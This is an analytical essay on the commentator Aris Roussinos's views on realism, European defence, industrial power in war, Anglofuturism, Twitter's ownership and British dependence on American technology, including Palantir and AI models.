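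Roussinos disagreed with realism as a theory in "How realists sacrificed their morality", the January 2024 essay in which he defended Shapps. The essay is about E.H. Carr, the British historian whose 1939 book *The Twenty Years' Crisis* attacked liberal hopes for world order. Roussinos argues that realism is unrealistic if it leaves out morality. He draws on a warning of Carr's, less remembered by his admirers, that power alone cannot support an international order because people will eventually revolt against it.

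Roussinos adds that realists make moral judgements anyway. Mearsheimer condemned Israel's war in Gaza as a crime and said he would condemn it even if it worked. Colby wanted America to defer more to Israel's judgement but not to Ukraine's. Colby might give a strategic reason for the difference, that the two wars make different demands on the forces he wants to keep for China, but the essay does not consider this. Roussinos admits that critics of liberalism, "including myself", may come to dread the harder world they have been predicting.

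The moral half of Carr's argument is less visible in Roussinos's later work. In January 2026 Roussinos predicted that "paths of naked self-interest" would become normal for European states and gave Hungary and Turkey as successful examples. He called Hungary's policy "essentially amoral", so this was a forecast more than an endorsement. But in March he argued against joining the war on Iran on grounds of national interest, and listed deference to international law among the prime minister's flaws.

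### What had changed by 2026

In 2023 Roussinos hoped that Europeans could build up their own power inside Nato, and in 2024 he saw a danger that America would be too busy to defend Europe. In "Britain's Atlantic subordination", his Greenland essay of January 2026, he saw America itself as the threat. He thought the least alarming reading of Trump's words was that Nato's promise of mutual defence was "already defunct". The Europe he now described was closer to Streeck's than to the autonomous one he had predicted. He said the European Union had become "a sleeping giant without a brain", because its members' interests differ too much for it to hold to one policy.

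His view of Ukraine changed too. In 2024 he valued Ukrainian resistance because it gave Britain and its allies time to rearm. In 2026 he argued that supporting Ukraine had made Britain more afraid of Russia, which tied it more closely to Washington. He thought Britain could not protect itself against American demands until the war was settled, so he wanted it to join France and Italy in talking to Moscow, and to put home defence ahead of "any lingering dreams of defending America's Pacific empire".

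Both views can be true, since the same policy may give Britain time and increase its dependence. Which view should guide Britain depends on how it uses that time and whether a settlement would hold. If Russia used a bad peace to rebuild its army, Britain would need American protection more than before. Roussinos admits that it is hard to think of a satisfactory way out.

Roussinos had also come to doubt that Britain could find soldiers. In 2024 he called it a valid question whether young people would fight but largely left it aside, and a year later he put it near the centre of his argument. The northern English cities where the Army finds many of its recruits had seen riots in the summer of 2024, and he thought conscription would meet mass resistance, as the attempt to impose it on Ireland had in 1918. He gives no recruiting figures or surveys to support this, and riots involving a small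 minority are weak evidence of how a whole generation would respond to an attack.

### Whether factories decide wars

Much of this rests on the belief that the country that makes more will win. The Council on Geostrategy, a London think tank, shares that belief and argues that decades of globalisation have hollowed out British and American industry, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK should lead Europe as US looks east think tank says*. The think tank wants Britain to lead on European security, whereas Roussinos in 2024 expected the British Army to play a supporting role, perhaps under European command.

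An essay in UnHerd, written after the Iran war began, makes a similar case with economic figures. The mostly rich countries of the OECD produced 80 per cent of the world's output at the turn of the millennium and produce 60 per cent now. But total output is a poor guide to military strength, because it includes services such as legal advice as well as goods such as steel. Britain, for example, has a large economy but cannot make its own steel, as Roussinos complains.

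Industrial production helps a country in war only if the country survives long enough to use it. The usual evidence for the importance of factories is the Second World War, in which the Allies greatly outproduced Germany and Japan. But France fell in six weeks in 1940, although France and Britain together had more industry than Germany. Roussinos quotes Jack Watling of RUSI, who argues similarly that Britain used to lose the early battles and win the war, but can no longer do so because modern weapons take years to build. In the first weeks of a war, Britain would depend on what it already had in its depots.

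More recent wars support the theory less. In November 2023 Roussinos pointed out that Russia was richer and stronger than Ukraine and said that this "basic equation" had not changed. Russia is still richer and stronger, but it has not won, partly because richer countries have supplied Ukraine. Roussinos himself says that America's bombing of the Houthis in Yemen, a far weaker enemy than Iran, "entirely failed". A state with superior production can keep fighting but may not get the political result it wants.

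A long war over Taiwan would probably fit the theory better, because both sides would lose ships and missiles that only shipyards and factories could replace. Roussinos's premises imply that America would be in serious danger of losing such a war to China, the world's greatest industrial power. He worries about what the war would do to Europe but does not use his argument to work out who would win.

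Military AI complicates the comparison, because a country can be ahead in software but behind in manufacturing. Some of it should favour China, which has more factories. Software that steers a drone or recognises a truck only has to be good enough for the job, and copying it costs almost nothing, so the side with more drones gains more from it.

An American lead in the strongest AI models might still matter more if those models could do what factories cannot, such as break into an enemy's networks or plan a campaign faster than human staff. They might also speed up the design of new weapons. These advantages would be greatest at the start of a war, when one side might disable the other's communications before production mattered. They would matter less in a longer war, because even a program that tracks an incoming missile perfectly needs an interceptor to stop it. The lead would also have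 to last, because if China caught up within a year, it would have similar models before America could build a new shipyard and launch a warship from it.

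## Who should control technology: the state, the platforms and the tech right

Roussinos's remedy for Britain's lack of industry is a programme of state-led building that he calls Anglofuturism. He set it out in *It's time for Anglofuturism* (UnHerd, 2022), during the contest for prime minister between Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak, neither of whom he thought had any answers.

### What he wanted Britain to build

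In the Britain Roussinos describes, every county town would have its own small modular reactor, a nuclear power station small enough for factories to build in sections. High-speed trains would link new towns of spacious homes, small family farms would secure the food supply, and electric airships would carry freight. British factories would build the offshore wind and wave power stations. Nearly everything on the list is large and heavy, and he does not mention computers, chips or AI.

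The state would have to organise all this. Roussinos thought Britain had lost so much state capacity, the ability to build, produce, defend and enforce, that only "a wartime level of mobilisation" would restore it. He blamed the faith in markets that governments had adopted after the crisis of the 1970s, and he dismissed Truss's plans as "cargo-cult Thatcherism". In his view, the government's mistake was to get out of companies' way decades ago, whereas free-market optimists expect companies to build once it does. He also rejected "fully automated luxury communism", a left-wing vision of abundance that relied on mining asteroids and other "unlikely tech fixes".

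He also denied being nostalgic. The Britain of the 1950s was gone, he wrote, and "there is no going back". Yet he took his standard from the post-war decades, when Britain built houses quickly and its scientists could lead the world. Melhuish (2025), in *A new Elizabethan age*, an article on the government research agency ARIA, calls this a forward-looking nostalgia. The description is fair but does little to weaken his argument, since one can admire the housebuilding of 1955 without wanting to return to that period.

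The physicist Richard Jones offers Roussinos some support in *Taking Anglofuturism seriously*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He shows that British productivity grew fastest between 1948 and 1972. That growth came just after the planning law of 1947, which many free-market reformers blame for today's stagnation. Jones dates the slowdown to the mid-2000s and, much like Roussinos, suspects that the market liberalism of the decades after 1980 caused it.

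But Jones also complains that Anglofuturists of all kinds call for worthy ends "without really specifying the means". This is true of Roussinos's 2022 essay, which names no ministry, budget or law. Nuclear power shows why the means matter. In 2014 Britain planned 18 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity, but only 3.2 were under construction when Jones wrote. He thinks the basic problem with the new power station at Hinkley Point was that ministers turned to China for money and France for construction, because the British state had lost the will and ability to provide either itself.

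### What others made of the word

UnHerd has credited Roussinos with coining "Anglofuturism", but he told the Substack writer Sanders that the word came from an online commentator with the alias Drukpa Kunley, according to Sanders's *Anglofuturism*. A co-host of the podcast that later took the name wrote in UnHerd in October 2025 that the idea came from anonymous Twitter accounts, which used AI image generators around 2022 to make joking pictures of British spaceports and gleaming trains.

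Ough and Drysdale kept the jokes in their podcast, *Anglofuturism*, which promises Georgian townhouses on the moon, a reactor under every village green and "the highest GDP per capita in the Milky Way". Jones uses "Anglofuturism" more widely, for a loose movement of campaigners who want easier planning rules, more houses and cheaper energy. One of these groups, UKDayOne, emphasises AI as well as nuclear power. Jones places the movement on the centre right and says Roussinos's darker version owed less to Adam Smith than to Thomas Hobbes, the philosopher who thought that people need a powerful state to keep them safe. By the autumn of 2025 the Conservative politician Robert Jenrick had given Anglofuturism a joking endorsement, and the podcast's producer was asking in the New Statesman (2025) what it could offer progressives.

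This new mood is a long way from the original essay, in which Roussinos wasn't sure that the British state would last the decade. He seems to have found the mood a little sad. Roussinos (2025), in *Could Anglofuturism liberate Britain*, described bright young people dreaming of "whimsical tea parties on Mars, like galactic refugees". He wanted to raise Britain to the level of "a functioning northwest European country" before anyone conquered Mars. He also thought it tragic that people had to tinker with "AI prompts" to see a Britain that worked. He mentions AI here only as a way of making pictures.

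He also thought the tax and planning reforms discussed by the think tanks that had joined the cause would widen the gap between London and the north of England, unless the government put as much effort into rebuilding northern industry.

Critics still call Anglofuturism nostalgic. O'Reilly (2025), in *Anglofuturism won't save Britain*, describes it as a wish to combine the technology of the 2050s with the population and cultural power of the 1850s. Roussinos had rejected the imperial part of this nine months earlier, writing that he wanted an "inward-looking programme of national regeneration". O'Reilly's criticism is stronger on population. In 2022 Roussinos objected to immigration mainly because, he said, cheap labour had created an illusion of prosperity, but in 2025 he accused the state of "demographic vandalism against the British people".

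### Whether Westminster could carry it out

In 2022 Roussinos called the British state "our ark in the coming storm". Thirteen months later, in "Will Dominic Cummings destroy Westminster?" (2023), he wrote that Brexit had proved that the state "cannot reform itself". The article considered a new party proposed by Cummings, who had run the Brexit campaign and then advised Boris Johnson in Downing Street.

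Cummings wanted government to use data and work more like a technology company. In *What needs to change about the British government*, a later lecture in Oxford, he said that the Whitehall of 1795 had more in common with today's SpaceX than today's Whitehall does. Roussinos agreed that the system was rotten and shared Cummings's wish to destroy the Conservative Party, but doubted that he could win, because the opponents who had beaten him before were still in place. He also found Cummings's aims surprisingly mild. Cummings wanted a working state that was tough on crime and good for growth, which made him "a Kerensky rather than a Lenin", a reformer trying to save a system before revolutionaries could bring it down.

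Cummings had boasted that data was behind much of his success in the Brexit referendum, and his enemies had accused the data company Cambridge Analytica of tricking the public into voting to leave. Roussinos thought both stories were fantasies about "dark data voodoo". He suggested that people had voted to leave because they had watched the country decline for years.

In 2025, Roussinos's own model of a capable government was Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew, a state rather than a company. He also compared the young British right to the Irish nationalists who broke away from Westminster a century ago, and asked whether Anglofuturism was meant to reform the British state or replace it. He left the question open, which is a serious gap in a programme that depends on the state. If Westminster cannot reform itself, it can hardly run a wartime mobilisation, and if Anglofuturists must replace it first,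 it is unclear who would order the reactors in the meantime.

### Who should own Twitter

Roussinos does not want the state to take over online platforms. In "Elon Musk must destroy Twitter" (UnHerd, November 2022), he hoped Musk, the site's new owner, would wreck it for good.

When Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion, liberals feared he would turn it against them, and people on the right hoped he would. Roussinos thought both sides had misunderstood where its influence came from. Facebook had taken the advertising that used to pay for journalism, so media companies began making short videos for Facebook's users. Then Facebook changed its algorithms to show fewer of them. Companies such as Vice, where Roussinos had worked, came close to collapse, and the journalists who lost their jobs gathered on Twitter. Newsrooms began to judge a story by whether people there were discussing it, and politicians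 came to feel they had dealt with a problem once they tweeted about it.

If Twitter does harm by crowding journalists and politicians into one place, as Roussinos argued, a better owner would make little difference. He suggested that Musk load the servers into a rocket and fire them into the sun, after which he thought information would again spread through many channels. His explanation is convincing for journalists, whose habits he knew well, but less useful for understanding the millions of other users. It was also a poor forecast. By 21 December UnHerd was running another of his essays, titled "Who will rule Twitter next?", and the site survives as X.

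In his May 2023 UnHerd essay on drones, Roussinos returned to the liberals whom the sale had alarmed. He wrote that they would not fear social media had fallen into the wrong hands if it were not "primarily a weapon".

The alarm at Musk's purchase doesn't show that people saw Twitter primarily as a weapon. People would also worry if one man bought their city's water supply, which nobody thinks of as primarily a weapon, because they would depend on something he could run as he liked. Social Europe's *Killing Twitter* raises this kind of objection to Musk's purchase, pointing out that he had taken the company private and so had no shareholders to answer to. A user could share that concern while thinking of Twitter as a public square, or just as a place to hear the news. Roussinos's explanation probably fits part of the alarm, though, because some people did see the site as he says they did.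 A commentary in Fortune (2022) remarked that anyone who wanted to dominate public debate and squash opponents might want to own it.

It also clashes with his claim six months earlier, in November 2022, that liberals were wrong about what Twitter was. If they were, their fear is weak evidence of what social media is for.

Later events suggest that the liberals had understood the sale better than he had. An essay in UnHerd (2025) argued that Musk had tipped the 2024 presidential election to Donald Trump by buying Twitter and drawing other technology magnates to Trump's side. That claim can't be tested, but the essay also described the campaign of posts that Musk was then directing at Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, over grooming gangs. An owner who can trouble a foreign government in this way has real power, regardless of why journalists first joined the site.

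### Trump's technology allies

The summary of Roussinos's Tablet essay on Europe's post-liberal states links the end of liberalism to the end of American empire. It does not mention technology, but if it is right, one might infer that a European government would be rash to run its hospitals and armies on American software. That inference is not very secure, because companies can outlast the power of their home country, as London's banks and insurers did when Britain lost its empire. A European customer has more to fear from an America that is still strong and willing to use its companies as a threat.

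In January 2025 Roussinos wrote of "the collapsed Biden order", but he did not think American power over Britain had collapsed with it. He called Trump Britain's "imperial overlord" and expected the British right to copy the new American ideas, as it had copied the old ones. British post-liberals were claiming Trump's victory as their own, but Roussinos denied that the new ideas were post-liberal. He called them right-wing progressivism, a belief in rapid growth and technology in which results matter more than doctrine. He approved of much of it, including Trump's emphasis on rebuilding the old industrial regions.

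He said little about the tech right itself, the founders and investors allied with Trump, and named neither Musk nor Palantir, the American data company. He called the group "Big Tech oligarchs", but treated their hostility to Starmer's government as an "opening" that the Conservatives and their rivals on the right would compete to use. He did not ask what the tech right might want in return.

He was much harsher about the British government's attempts to control the platforms. He said that its online safety law protected the political class from the public, and that ministers were trying to turn the murder of three girls in Southport into a story about American technology companies. He had made the same complaint in 2022, saying that an earlier government had responded to a jihadist's murder of the MP David Amess by talking about Twitter trolls. Although he wants a stronger state, he seems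 to want it to have more power only once different people are running it.

A year later, when Trump was threatening Denmark over Greenland, Roussinos saw American pressure as a danger to Europe and warned against technical dependence on Washington. He had clearly changed his mind about the American government, but not necessarily about the technology companies, because the dependence he meant was on American arms.

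### Whether Britain can have AI of its own

A medium-sized country may be unable to build a leading AI model, however well it is governed. If so, Britain can only choose which foreign supplier to depend on. *When Missions Fail* (2023), an Oxford working paper on post-war technology policy, offers some historical support for this objection. Britain spent heavily on advanced technology after the war in the hope of leapfrogging the United States. In the 1970s officials accepted that it should stop trying, and they cut the programmes back.

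Roussinos holds up this period as an example. In 2025 he named Concorde among Britain's most inspiring visions of the future, but Britain had to share its cost with France, and only the two countries' national airlines bought it. In AI, Britain produced a leading company, DeepMind, which started in London in 2010, but Google bought it four years later.

The British state already depends on American suppliers for more than arms. In November 2023 Palantir won a £330 million contract to build a data platform for the health service in England, the largest technology contract the service had ever signed, according to the London Review of Books' *Collective Property, Private Control*. *Sovereignty for sale*, a commentary on such contracts, says that Palantir also manages data for the British police and armed forces, and that its leaders have close ties to the Trump administration. In June 2026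 the House of Commons science and technology committee called for the company to lose the health contract. The Spectator Australia's *The rise of Palantir Derangement Syndrome* (2026) mocked the MPs for attacking a system that, according to the article, would help hospitals save lives.

Ministers could replace Palantir if they had to, because a British company could plausibly write software that combines hospital records. Replacing a leading American AI model would be far harder, because training one takes enormous computing power as well as skilled people.

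Roussinos wrote in 2025 that "the quest to remain world-leading" had caused Britain's decline, and that the country should put its own people's security and prosperity first. Applied to AI, this would mean giving up the race for the best model and asking what the country needs. A hospital can manage with the second-best model, but an army might not if its enemy has the best one.

Singapore, the example Roussinos prefers, courted foreign multinationals under Lee Kuan Yew and had a government competent enough to bargain with them, so it does not show that a small country can do without foreign technology. Its approach is hard to reconcile with his complaint that Britain has become a "theme park for international capital", but it suggests a better use for his idea of state capacity, which is to bargain with foreign suppliers. Jones writes that the British state now lacks the capacity even to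 be "an informed and effective contractor". A government with its own engineers could keep its data in a form that another supplier could use. It could also keep a model that anybody may download, known as an open model, running on its own computers in case an American company cut off access. This backup would probably be weaker, but Britain could afford it.
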